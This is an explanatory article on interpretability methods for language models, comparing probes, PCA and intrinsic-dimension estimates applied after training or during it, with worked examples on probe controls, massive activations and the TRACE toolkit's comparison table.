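# Studying Model Internals After Training or During It: Probes, PCA, Intrinsic Dimension and In-Training Measurement

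## The approaches and how they have been compared

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Nobody specifies how the network should do its job, so researchers have to examine the network itself to find out, in a field called interpretability. Some interpretability methods test whether a particular piece of information, such as the tense of a verb, is present in the network's internal values. Others describe the overall shape that those values form. Researchers can apply either kind to a finished network, to copies saved at intervals during training, or to a network that is still in training.

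*TRACE* (Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas, 2025) introduces a toolkit of the same name for measuring language models during training, and compares several of these approaches in a table. The table is a convenient starting point, although its columns combine two different questions.

### From training run to hidden state

A language model receives text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a score to every token that might come next. Its weights start out random, so its first predictions are useless. The training software feeds it a batch of text, computes the loss, which measures how wrong the predictions were, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. Each update is called a training step. Pythia-70M, a small public model with 70 million weights, was trained for 143,000 steps.

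The model processes tokens through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in one vector (a list of numbers) per token and computes a new vector for the next layer. A token's vector at a given layer is its hidden state. The analysis code behind *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) uses the usual numbering, in which a model with *L* layers yields *L* + 1 hidden states per token. Hidden state 0 is the token's vector before the first layer, and the model computes its final scores from hidden state *L*.

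The demonstration model in the TRACE paper is tiny, with two layers and 96 numbers in each hidden state, but a five-token sentence still produces 15 vectors, or 1,440 numbers, none of which are labeled.

Programmers usually get hidden states by attaching a hook to a layer. The documentation for *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook* in PyTorch, a software library for building neural networks, describes one kind of hook, a function that runs every time a layer has computed its output. If the function returns a value, that value replaces the output, so this kind of hook can change a hidden state as well as copy it.

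A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one training step. It does not contain hidden states, so a researcher who wants those from step 5,000 has to load that step's checkpoint and run text through the model. This can be done years after training has ended.

The methods give different kinds of results, and probing gives a score. The researcher trains a small classifier to predict labels from a model's hidden states, keeping the model's weights fixed, and then measures its accuracy on examples held out from training. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) did this for individual words. Given the hidden state for *walked*, one classifier had to predict the base form *walk* and another the past tense. High accuracy at a layer means a simple classifier can recover the property from that layer's hidden states.

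PCA ranks directions by how much the hidden states vary along them and gives each direction's share of the total variation. Researchers often reduce this to a single number, such as how many directions are needed to cover 99% of the variation.

An estimate of intrinsic dimension is also a single number. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes it as the smallest number of variables needed to describe the data points. This ideally equals the number of principal components needed to explain all the variation when the data are flat, but it can be smaller when they are curved. For example, points along a coiled wire spread out in three directions, so PCA needs three components, yet one coordinate, the distance along the wire, locates every point. Unlike a probe, neither number identifies the features. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) write in *Geometric Signatures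 of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* that such measures "tell us how complex the features are, but not *what* they are".

In-training measurement takes readings at regular step intervals while the model is training. The readings can be probe scores, PCA counts, intrinsic dimensions or other measures.

### The comparison in the TRACE paper

Aljaafari and colleagues presented their toolkit in the system demonstrations track of EMNLP 2025, a conference on computational linguistics. In their July 2025 preprint, they compare it with two hand-scripted workflows and with TransformerLens, a library for inspecting the internals of language models. Seven rows of their comparison table follow, slightly reworded.

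| | Post-hoc probing | PCA or ID by hand | TransformerLens | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the analysis runs | After training | After training | During training or afterwards | During training or afterwards |
| Temporal resolution | Sparse: limited to checkpoints | Sparse | Sparse: limited to checkpoints | High: a reading every N steps |
| Models supported | Any checkpoint | Any checkpoint | Only those from Hugging Face, with limits | Any custom model written in PyTorch |
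| Effort for the user | High: custom scripts | High | High: custom pipelines | Low: one configuration file |
| Causal intervention | No | No | Partial: the user must write scripts | Partial: the user must write scripts |
| Emergence detection | No | No | No | Yes |
| Early stopping | No | No | No | Yes, from live signals |

"Post-hoc" means done after the fact, on saved weights. "ID" stands for intrinsic dimension. Hugging Face is a company whose site distributes models. Causal intervention means changing something inside the model, such as a hidden state, and observing what changes downstream. Emergence detection means finding when in training a feature first appears. Early stopping means ending a run before its scheduled end, here because the internal readings have settled.

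The four options differ less in the remaining rows. All get a "Yes" for tracking individual layers. TRACE and TransformerLens also get a "Yes" for monitoring gradients and loss, while probing gets "Indirect". TRACE gets "Yes (native)" for training support, TransformerLens gets "Partial", and the hand-scripted workflows get "No".

The people who drew up this table also built TRACE, and they did not give any rival a clearly better entry than their own tool in any row. This is ordinary practice in papers that introduce software. Jahan, Rajput and colleagues (2026) include a similar table in *Hierarchical Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Transformer Architectures* for DEFault++, their tool for finding programming faults in transformers (the network design behind most current language models). Of the ten techniques listed, only DEFault++ has a tick for identifying the root cause of a fault.

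But Jahan and colleagues also compared DEFault++ with four earlier techniques on a common benchmark and tested it with developers. In a study with 21 participants, the share of correct repairs rose from 57.1% without the tool to 83.3% with it. The TRACE paper has no comparable evidence for an entry like "Low" for user effort. It demonstrates TRACE on small models trained on artificial sentences, which the authors describe as a functional evaluation. They did not time users or run the four options on the same task, so the entries are best taken as the developers' own description of what they set out to improve.

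### What to measure, and when to measure it

The columns also mix different kinds of things. Probing, PCA and intrinsic-dimension estimation are kinds of measurement, TRACE and TransformerLens are pieces of software, and "post-hoc", in the heading of the probing column, describes when the measurement is made. The columns also overlap, because TRACE runs probes and two kinds of dimension estimate, one based on PCA and one on TwoNN, a method that uses the distances between neighbouring points. Comparing TRACE with probing therefore compares a tool with one of its own parts, and what TRACE adds is mostly a schedule for taking measurements during training.

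In their discussion of related work, Aljaafari and colleagues acknowledge that probes and sparse autoencoders (another method for extracting features from hidden states) "can be adapted for use during training", though researchers typically apply them afterwards and have to integrate them by hand. They also draw on the after-training approach themselves. In the worked example in their appendix, they trained their probes on saved checkpoints, and their toolkit's sample configuration loads ready-made probes from files.

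Several entries in the table look different once the two choices are separated. "After training" in the post-hoc column is true by definition. "Sparse" describes how often someone saved the weights, not probes or PCA themselves. *Optimal Representation Size* (2026) applies both methods to ten checkpoints of Pythia-70M, at steps 2, 8, 32, 128, 512, 2,000, 5,000, 20,000, 80,000 and 143,000. It has no readings in the 63,000 steps between the last two, where a tool that measured every 500 steps (the interval in the TRACE demonstration) would take about 126. But four of the ten checkpoints fall before step 500, when that tool would take its first reading. A researcher who controls the training run can also save the weights every 500 steps, though this uses more disk space. One who works with somebody else's model can only use the checkpoints its developers released.

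The "No" under emergence detection is harder to defend. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) used only published checkpoints. They fitted a crosscoder, a shared dictionary of features, to three checkpoints at a time, and report that it identifies features that emerge, persist or disappear during training. A crosscoder is neither a probe nor a dimension estimate, but ordinary probes can also detect emergence from checkpoints. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) follows probe scores over the checkpoints of six speech models and reports that stable layer-by-layer patterns appear in a Wav2Vec2 model between steps 10,000 and 50,000.

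If "post-hoc probing" in the table means probing a single finished model, it cannot reveal when anything emerged. But then the entry for temporal resolution should not mention checkpoints, because a single model has no temporal resolution.

In the intervention row, "No" is a fair description of a probe, which only reads hidden states, but people who use probes can still intervene. Li and Subramani added vectors to the hidden states of finished models, for example the difference between the average "-ing" form and the average "-ed" form, and then used their probe to check whether the predicted inflection had changed. They needed access to the layers and some extra code, but did not need to intervene at a particular moment in training.

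Early stopping is the entry that really does depend on timing. A measurement taken after a run has ended cannot end it sooner.

It therefore makes more sense to arrange the approaches in a grid, with the kind of measurement down the side and the timing along the top. Li and Subramani's main experiment belongs in the column for final models. They probed 25 finished models, from BERT Base with 110 million weights to Llama 3.1 8B with 8 billion. They then used the same kind of probe on intermediate checkpoints of two of those models, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B, which belong in the next column. The checkpoints revealed how accuracy changed during training, which the finished models could not show. Accuracy on inflection was already high at the earliest checkpoints, while accuracy on base forms was highest early and tended to decline as training went on. The TRACE demonstration is an example of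 measurement inside the training loop, with hooks that read a two-layer model every 500 steps.

| | Final model | Checkpoint series | Inside the training loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Probe** | Li and Subramani: base form and inflection in 25 models | Li and Subramani: the same properties in OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B | Aljaafari and colleagues: semantic roles and parts of speech |
| **PCA** | Li and Subramani: share of components needed at each layer | *Optimal Representation Size*: Pythia-70M at ten steps | Aljaafari and colleagues: PCA-based estimator |
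| **Intrinsic dimension** | Lee and colleagues: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia | Lee and colleagues: three sizes of Pythia during training | Aljaafari and colleagues: TwoNN estimator |

Every cell has at least one entry, though some have more than others. Lee and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on language models studied their final state. The entries in the right-hand column all use one toolkit, but other software takes different measurements inside the training loop. DEFault++ records, among other things, how widely each token spreads its attention over the other tokens and how much certain weight matrices are changing. TRACE tracks the curvature of the loss in addition to using probes and estimating dimension.

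Moving along a row changes the number and timing of the readings but not their quality. If a probe's accuracy at the last step is weak evidence of whether the model uses the information, a thousand such accuracies collected during training have the same weakness.

The distinction between the second and third columns is also less sharp than it looks. A script that analysed each checkpoint as soon as the training software saved it would be using saved weights, but it could still produce its result in time for someone to stop the run.

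## What a probe measures in a trained model

Probing a finished model is the simplest case. Researchers who probe checkpoints, or a network still in training, repeat the same procedure at more than one training step.

### Training a probe

*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's hidden states carry the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. It uses prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", which a model should continue with *are*, not *is*. The researchers combined 20 nouns, each in singular and plural form, with eight phrases like "to the cabinet" to make 320 prompts. The noun in the added phrase is always singular, so it doesn't reveal the subject's number. The researchers didn't have to label the prompts by hand, because they knew which form of the subject they had put in each one.

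They then ran Pythia-6.9B on every prompt with its weights frozen. For each prompt, they kept the last layer's hidden state at the last token, a vector of 4,096 numbers.

A probe's results depend on which token and layer it reads. Most current language models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at *The* cannot reflect a noun that comes later. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) showed this with five-word sentences in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*. Their probes predicted a word's properties very poorly from the tokens before it in a Llama model, but well from every position in BERT, where each token draws on the text on both sides. Researchers who probe every layer usually pick the best one on a separate set of examples, so that the choice does not inflate the final score.

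The classifier is usually a logistic regression. For a hidden state *h* it computes

$$P(\text{plural} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where *w* is a vector of weights, one for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, and training had produced *w* = (2, −1) and *b* = −0.5. A prompt about keys with *h* = (1.2, 0.4) gets 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, which the formula turns into a probability of 0.82, so the probe predicts "plural". A prompt about one key with *h* = (0.3, 0.9) gets −0.8, or 0.31, and the probe predicts "singular". Training adjusts *w* and *b* so that the correct labels get high probabilities, usually with a penalty on large weights. The result amounts to a direction in the space of hidden states: the further a state lies along *w*, the more plural it looks to the probe.

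A probe has to be scored on examples that were not used to fit it. He and colleagues divided the prompts into five groups, trained the probe on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had been held out once. Each probe had 4,096 weights and only about 256 training prompts, so it could fit almost any labelling of those prompts, including a random one, and its accuracy on them would be uninformative. On held-out prompts, a linear probe of the finished model scored 1.00.

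### Why high accuracy can mislead

Even a perfect score on held-out data may reflect the probe and the examples more than anything the model has learned. Each way this can happen needs its own control.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed memorization by probes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied ELMo, a 2018 language model now of historical interest, but researchers still use their control tasks. Their main example was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe assigns each word one of 45 tags. A probe can do well at this by memorizing that *walk* goes with "verb", without learning anything about the word's role in the sentence (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025).

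To measure how much a probe can memorize, Hewitt and Liang built a control task. They drew a random tag for every distinct word and gave the word that tag wherever it occurred. *Walk* might count as a preposition in every sentence. No fact about English predicts these tags, so the probe has to learn them word by word. They called the difference between the two accuracies selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

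A linear probe on ELMo's first layer scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones. Its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0 points. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The MLP's 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo because the MLP could learn almost any assignment of tags to words.

| Probe | Hidden states | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
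|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 units | ELMo, first layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 units | ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Linear | ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear | Untrained context layers | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

Shrinking the MLP from 1,000 internal units to 10 barely reduced its accuracy on real tags and raised its selectivity to 16.6. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. Accuracy is 0.6 points higher on the first layer, but selectivity is 5.4 points higher on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe that relies on it.

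This explanation also points to a weakness of the method. If hidden states preserve the word's identity, they contain what a probe needs to predict the random tags too, so the control score depends on the hidden states as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raised this objection after a probe based on prompting scored 74.48% on random tags. That probe would have ranked as the least selective in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

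High selectivity also has limits as evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats it as a sign that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property", but the last row of the table gives reason for caution. For that row, Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors but passed them through context layers with random weights. These layers had learned nothing about sentences, yet the probe still reached 96.3% accuracy and a selectivity of 20.6. The difference between this row and the rows above it is a better measure of what training ELMo's context layers added.

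A control task also has to match the shortcut that the researcher suspects, which is not always word identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether copying a hidden state into another run of the model, called patching, succeeds. The states come from different points in a model's written reasoning, and early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes beat this control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. AUC is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, and guessing gives 0.5.

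Probing an untrained copy of the network shows what the hidden states carry before any learning. A study by He and colleagues asked Pythia-6.9B questions like "Which is greater, 64 or 84?" and probed for the order of the two numbers. The probe scored 1.00 on the trained model, but their number probes already scored between 0.86 and 0.89 on the same network with its initial random weights. A random network gives different numbers different vectors, and the probe may have learned a value for each one. He and colleagues conclude that these results do not show that the model encodes the comparison. The singular/plural probe provides stronger evidence of something learned in training, since it scored 0.60 on the untrained network, where chance is 0.50.

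Another useful check is to train the same classifier on the input alone, for instance on which tokens each prompt contains. If this baseline is as accurate as the probe trained on hidden states, the probe's accuracy is not evidence about the model. On the singular/plural prompts, the baseline stayed near chance.

The untrained network is still needed as a baseline alongside a word-count classifier. In another task from the same study, the probe had to tell whether the first or the second person named in a short story was about to receive an object. Each story came in two versions with the same words in a different order and opposite labels. A word-count classifier must give both versions the same answer, so it cannot beat 50%, but the probe of the untrained network scored 0.93.

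The remaining control is how the examples are split. He and colleagues kept all prompts with the same noun in the same group, so the probe was never tested on a noun it had trained on, such as *keys*. They showed the effect of the split in a related experiment, where they trained probes to recognize 35 categories of words from the rows of Pythia-160M's readout, the matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for every token. When they split the tokens at random, 37% of the positive test tokens had a variant in the training set, such as *Dog* for *dog*. Keeping variants together lowered the median accuracy only from 0.874 to 0.841, but accuracy for one category, nouns for relations, dropped to 0.500, which is chance, so all of the apparent success in that category had come from variants on both sides of the split.

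Splitting the data by word also makes Hewitt and Liang's control task useless, because a probe cannot learn the random tag of a word that is not in its training data. The control task, which measures memorization by word, is therefore an alternative to splitting by word, which prevents that memorization.

### Decoded, used and expressed

With these controls in place, a good score is evidence that a simple classifier can decode the property from the hidden states. Whether the model uses this information and whether its output expresses it are separate questions, and each needs its own evidence.

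Decoding and expression can come apart for a simple geometric reason. A model's score for a token is the dot product of the last hidden state with that token's row of the readout. It therefore prefers *likes* to *like* when

$$h \cdot (r_{\text{likes}} - r_{\text{like}}) > 0$$

where *r* stands for a readout row. The model is stuck with the direction given by the difference between these two rows, while a probe can learn whichever direction separates the labels best. With prompts such as "The author that admires the senators", He and colleagues found that a linear probe of the finished Pythia-1B recovered the subject's number with an accuracy of 1.00, up from 0.56 before training. The model itself preferred the correct verb form only 79% of the time.

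How much a model expresses also depends on the measure used. The larger Pythia-6.9B ranked the correct verb form above the wrong one for 75% of these prompts, but never ranked it first among all tokens.

A probe alone cannot show that a model uses a pattern. The researcher adds the probe afterwards, and it finds any pattern that predicts the labels, whether or not the model's later layers respond to it. In the clearest case, probes on the untrained Pythia's hidden states reached at least 86% accuracy on number comparison, although the network had not yet learned to use those states.

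To test use, a researcher has to change the hidden state and let the model carry on from there. One option is to remove the probe's direction:

$$h' = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

In the two-number example above, this turns (1.2, 0.4) into (0.4, 0.8). Every state treated this way has a dot product of zero with *w*, so the old probe now gives the same answer for all prompts. The researcher feeds *h′* to the next layer and checks whether the model still chooses correctly between *are* and *is*. The researcher can instead push the state along *w* and check whether a singular subject now gets a plural verb.

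If the verb changes after the edit, and random changes of the same size have no such effect, the model's output depends on that direction. If the verb stays the same, the model may not use the information, or it may hold another copy along a different direction, so it makes sense to train a new probe on the edited states to check whether the property is gone. Damage to unrelated predictions would suggest that the edit removed more than grammatical number.

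The strength of the evidence also depends on what the researcher checks after an edit. Li and Subramani judged their edits to inflection by their probe's prediction. A change in the word the model produces would be stronger evidence that the model uses the inflection information.

He and colleagues rebuilt the final readout of Pythia-1B as a sum of features, each a direction shared by a group of tokens, and picked the eight that contributed most to the choice between *are* and *is*. They then applied the rebuilt readout to hidden states from training step 1,000, using prompts they had not used to pick the features. Accuracy was 0.900 with all the features, 0.487 without those eight, and 0.931 when they removed comparable random features instead. This is causal evidence that the choice depends on a few directions. But they edited the readout, not the hidden states, so the experiment doesn't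 show which information the earlier layers use.

### Evidence that models encode more than they output

The examples so far involve small grammatical contrasts. Two studies of larger models test whether hidden states contain better answers to factual questions than the models' outputs do.

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had four models with 7 or 8 billion weights generate free-form answers to questions from ten datasets. They trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was right. The probes worked best on the answer itself, such as *Hartford* in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". For the instruction-tuned Mistral model on TriviaQA, probing there gave an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.71 at the last token of the response and 0.75 for the best method that used only the model's output scores.

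They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This raised accuracy on all three tasks they tried. The gain was small on questions the model mostly answered correctly, but in some cases it reached 30 to 40 percentage points on questions where the model usually gave a wrong answer or alternated between two answers.

The probes transferred poorly, however. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one dataset and tested it on another, it usually beat chance but rarely did better than the model's own output scores. These results indicate that the probes do not detect a general signal of truth.

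A probe that separates right answers from wrong ones across many questions might also be detecting only how unsure the model is. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares answers to the same question. The researchers used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each from instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Another language model marked the answers. If the sampled answers did not include the reference answer, the researchers added it.

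They measured knowledge as the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the correct answer gets the higher score. They compared a linear probe with three scores based on outputs: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. Gemma gave the answer "BMW" a probability of 0.761, presumably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. The generation probabilities ranked 3 of 8 pairs correctly, the probability of "True" ranked 5 correctly, and the probe ranked all 8 correctly.

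The probe outperformed every output-based score in all 12 combinations of model and question type. On average, its results were 40% better than those of the best output-based score, though the margin ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

This is good evidence of a gap between what a probe can decode and what the model expresses, but the size of the gap is less certain. Gekhman and colleagues define hidden knowledge as an advantage over every possible output-based score, but they tested only three. The "True" question was consistently the best of the three and is much of the reason Llama's gap is small, so a better prompt might narrow the gap in the other models too. Unlike the output-based scores, the probe was also trained on about 2,000 other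 questions with marked answers. Letting the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised average accuracy modestly, from 21.2% to 23.7%.

Neither experiment shows why the models fail to use what the probes can decode. Orgad and colleagues suggest that a tendency to produce likely wording may override accuracy, but testing that would require interventions like those described above.

### What a probe cannot find

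A probe measures only the property its labels mark, so it will miss any distinction the model has developed that nobody has thought to label. The singular/plural probe would score the same whether or not the model also distinguished living subjects from nonliving ones, and its score would give no reason to check. To study whether nouns were animate, Feng and colleagues needed a dataset with labels for that property.

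A low score does not prove that the information is absent, because it may be at another token or layer, or in a form that a linear classifier cannot read. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to predict which word each word in a sentence depends on. Their simplest probe reached 89.0% accuracy and their largest MLP 93.9%. The MLP may have picked up information that the simpler probe could not, but its selectivity was only 1.9, so it may also have memorized more.

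Probing only the final model does not reveal when in training a property appeared, either. The singular/plural probe scores 1.00 on the finished Pythia-6.9B, but He and colleagues needed published checkpoints to find that a linear probe already scored 0.93 at step 512 of 143,000.

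## Principal component analysis of hidden states

Unlike a probe, principal component analysis (PCA) doesn't need labels, so a researcher can use it without first guessing what the model has learned.

### From hidden states to components

The researcher runs *n* inputs through the model and keeps one hidden state from each. Stacked as rows, these vectors form a matrix *X* with *n* rows and *d* columns, where *d* is the length of a hidden state. The researcher then centres the data by subtracting each column's average from that column, and computes the covariance matrix:

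$$C = \frac{1}{n} X^\top X$$

Its diagonal holds the variance of each number in the hidden state, and the other entries record how pairs of numbers vary together. The principal components are the eigenvectors of *C*, which are the directions *v* that *C* stretches without turning:

$$C v = \lambda v$$

The components are at right angles to each other, and each eigenvalue *λ* is the variance of the hidden states along its component. The first component is the one with the largest eigenvalue. Component *i* explains this share of the total variance:

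$$p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, which were always equal and each had a variance of 2. The first component would be the diagonal direction (1, 1), with a variance of 4, which is 100% of the total.

Principal component analysis takes little compute. For 10,000 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, computing the covariance matrix takes about 170 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics card can do in seconds.

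### Counting directions

Apart from counting the components needed to reach a threshold, researchers have two common ways to condense the variances into one number. The participation ratio is

$$PR = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The participation ratio equals *D* if *D* directions have equal variance and the rest have none. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) points out that adding a direction with a tiny variance hardly changes the ratio, although it raises the rank of the matrix by one.

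Effective rank is based on the entropy of the shares:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

It also equals *D* when *D* directions share the variance equally. Neither measure has to match the intrinsic dimension when the data are curved.

If four directions have variances 4, 2, 1 and 1, the sum is 8 and the sum of squares is 22, so the participation ratio is 64/22, or about 2.9. Adding a fifth direction with a variance of 100 lowers the ratio to about 1.2, even though the other four variances are unchanged.

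| | Variances 4, 2, 1, 1 | Variances 100, 4, 2, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the first component | 50% | 93% |
| Participation ratio | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| Effective rank | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| Components needed for 90% of variance | 4 | 1 |
| Components needed for 99% of variance | 4 | 4 |

The hidden states vary in more directions than before, yet the participation ratio has fallen by more than half. The last two rows show that changing only the threshold can change whether the data seem to have become simpler.

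The number of inputs matters too. Chun and colleagues show that, under some simplifying assumptions, the usual estimate follows

$$\frac{1}{PR_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{q} + \frac{1}{PR_{\text{true}}}$$

where *q* is the number of neurons recorded. The *q* term matters mostly for brain recordings, since a researcher can read every number in a language model's hidden state. Ignoring that term, a true value of 50 comes out as about 33 with 100 inputs and 48 with 1,000. Few inputs also shrink differences: with 100 of them, a true increase from 50 to 100 looks like an increase from 33 to 50.

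Chun and colleagues derived a corrected estimator and tried it on Llama 3, using up to 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the usual estimate was much too low at every layer, but like the corrected one, it still rose towards the middle layers and then fell. Comparisons between layers or checkpoints are therefore more trustworthy than the absolute numbers if the inputs stay the same throughout.

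Noise can instead raise the estimate. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) gives the example of averaging each token's hidden states over a limited number of contexts. The leftover noise spreads almost evenly over all directions, which raises the participation ratio.

### Very large activations

Many real language models have a close counterpart to the direction with a variance of 100. A few numbers in the hidden states of certain tokens, usually the first token of the text, become enormous, and researchers call these numbers massive activations. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that the length of the first token's vector jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, typically in the early layers.

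They also proved that one such vector is enough to dominate the analysis. Let *M* be the squared length of the first token's vector and *R* the sum of the squared lengths of the others. Without centring, the first component's share is at least *M*/(*M* + *R*). In a 128-token text whose first vector is 1,000 times as long as each of the others, this bound is 1,000,000/1,000,127, or more than 99.98%.

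To test the cause, they removed what one part of Llama 3 8B's first layer adds to the first token. The spectral entropy (the logarithm of the effective rank, computed here without centring the data) then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits in later layers, instead of dropping to 0.02 bits.

A few very long vectors can still dominate PCA after centring, because centring only subtracts the same mean from every hidden state. Suppose one token in 100 has a vector of length 100 and the rest have length 1. After centring, the variance along the long vector's direction is still about 100² × 0.01 × 0.99 = 99, while the ordinary tokens contribute at most about 1 in total.

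In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) ran PCA on centred hidden states from the middle layers of ten models. The first component explained between 70% and 99.9% of the variance. They then repeated the PCA without the first token of each text, and again without any special tokens, such as the marker some models put at the start of a text.

| Model | All tokens | Without first token | Also without special tokens |
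|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

Dropping the first token works for GPT-2 and Llama, but in Pythia and Qwen other tokens also have very large activations. Filtering tokens by vector length is more general. In an early layer of Qwen3-8B, Delisle and Tan removed tokens whose vectors were more than five times the median length. This discarded 0.8% of the tokens and reduced the first component's share of the variance from 99.7% to 2.9%.

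Another option is to rescale every hidden state to the same length, which keeps all the tokens but discards any information in the lengths. Whitening is unsuitable here because it divides by the standard deviation along each component, which makes all the variances equal and so removes the differences in variance that PCA measures.

The dominant direction develops during training. Delisle and Tan found that the first component explained at most about 5% of the variance at any layer in three untrained copies of Pythia-160M, compared with over 90% in several middle layers of the trained model. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues saw massive activations appear around step 1,000 in Pythia-410M and Pythia-6.9B. A participation ratio computed over all tokens in the affected layers would drop at that point even if the distribution of ordinary tokens' hidden states had kept the same shape.

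Researchers can exclude the first token by analyzing only the hidden state of each text's last token. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) did this for checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Pythia in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. The effective rank at the last layer fell early in training, then grew two- to threefold, and later fell again, while the loss decreased almost steadily. PCA can thus reveal changes that are not visible in the loss curve. Li and colleagues describe the links between these phases and the models' abilities as mainly correlational.

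### Variance and importance

It is tempting to treat the first few components as the most important things a model represents, but the evidence is against this.

Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component in Pythia-1.4B almost exactly tracks the length of the hidden state vector, with a correlation above 0.999. This component contains little information about the text, since a regression on it explained 0.2% of the variation in the current token's frequency, compared with 93% for the full hidden state. Yet the models rely on this direction. Fixing it at its average value in Qwen 2.5 7B raised the loss from 2.58 to 8.44, while doing the same to random directions barely changed the loss.

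In Llama 3.1 8B, the same edit raised the loss from 2.60 to 4.61, but using the average for each token position restored it to 2.60. Llama's loss therefore depends on the direction having roughly the right value at each position, and the remaining variation along it seems to matter very little. A researcher studying content can reasonably ignore such a direction, but that does not mean the model works without it.

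Li and colleagues removed the ten directions with the most variance in the hidden states and tested the models on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Pythia-1B's accuracy changed only from 0.838 to 0.849. When they kept those ten directions and removed all the others, it dropped to 0.225, about what guessing among four answers would give. Keeping only the top 50 gave 0.318. Most of what the model needed for this task was in directions that a plot of the leading components would leave out.

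*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can happen in a controlled example. A small network learned to classify two features of its input, one a simple linear function and the other a complicated nonlinear one. It classified both perfectly on new examples. But in the layer just before the output, the simple feature accounted for more than 50% of the variance and the complicated one for only about 5%, so the leading components separated the examples by the simple feature alone.

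The gap narrowed when the network learned the complicated feature first, so part of the gap comes from the order of learning. The earlier experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) found that how common a feature was in the data and where it came in a sequence had similar effects.

PCA also can't show what a component means. To interpret one, a researcher has to look at the inputs at its two ends or compare it with labels, which brings back some of the work that PCA avoided. PCA's components are always at right angles, but the features a model uses may not be, so one component can mix several features. If two components have the same variance, like the two with a variance of 1 in the worked example, PCA doesn't determine their individual directions, because rotating the pair within their plane gives an equally good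 result.

PCA also misses curvature, as in the coiled wire example. If a model placed the months of the year around a circle, PCA would return two components of similar size, and you would have to plot the points to see that December sits next to January.

### PCA of a training path

Researchers also apply PCA to training itself. Each row of the matrix then contains the model's weights, or a set of measurements, at one training step. The first two components give a two-dimensional map of the path the model took. The calculation is the same as for hidden states, but the map can be misleading because the rows are in time order.

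Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, worked out what PCA does to a random walk, a path in which every step goes in a random direction. When the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps, component *k* explains this share of the variance:

$$p_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

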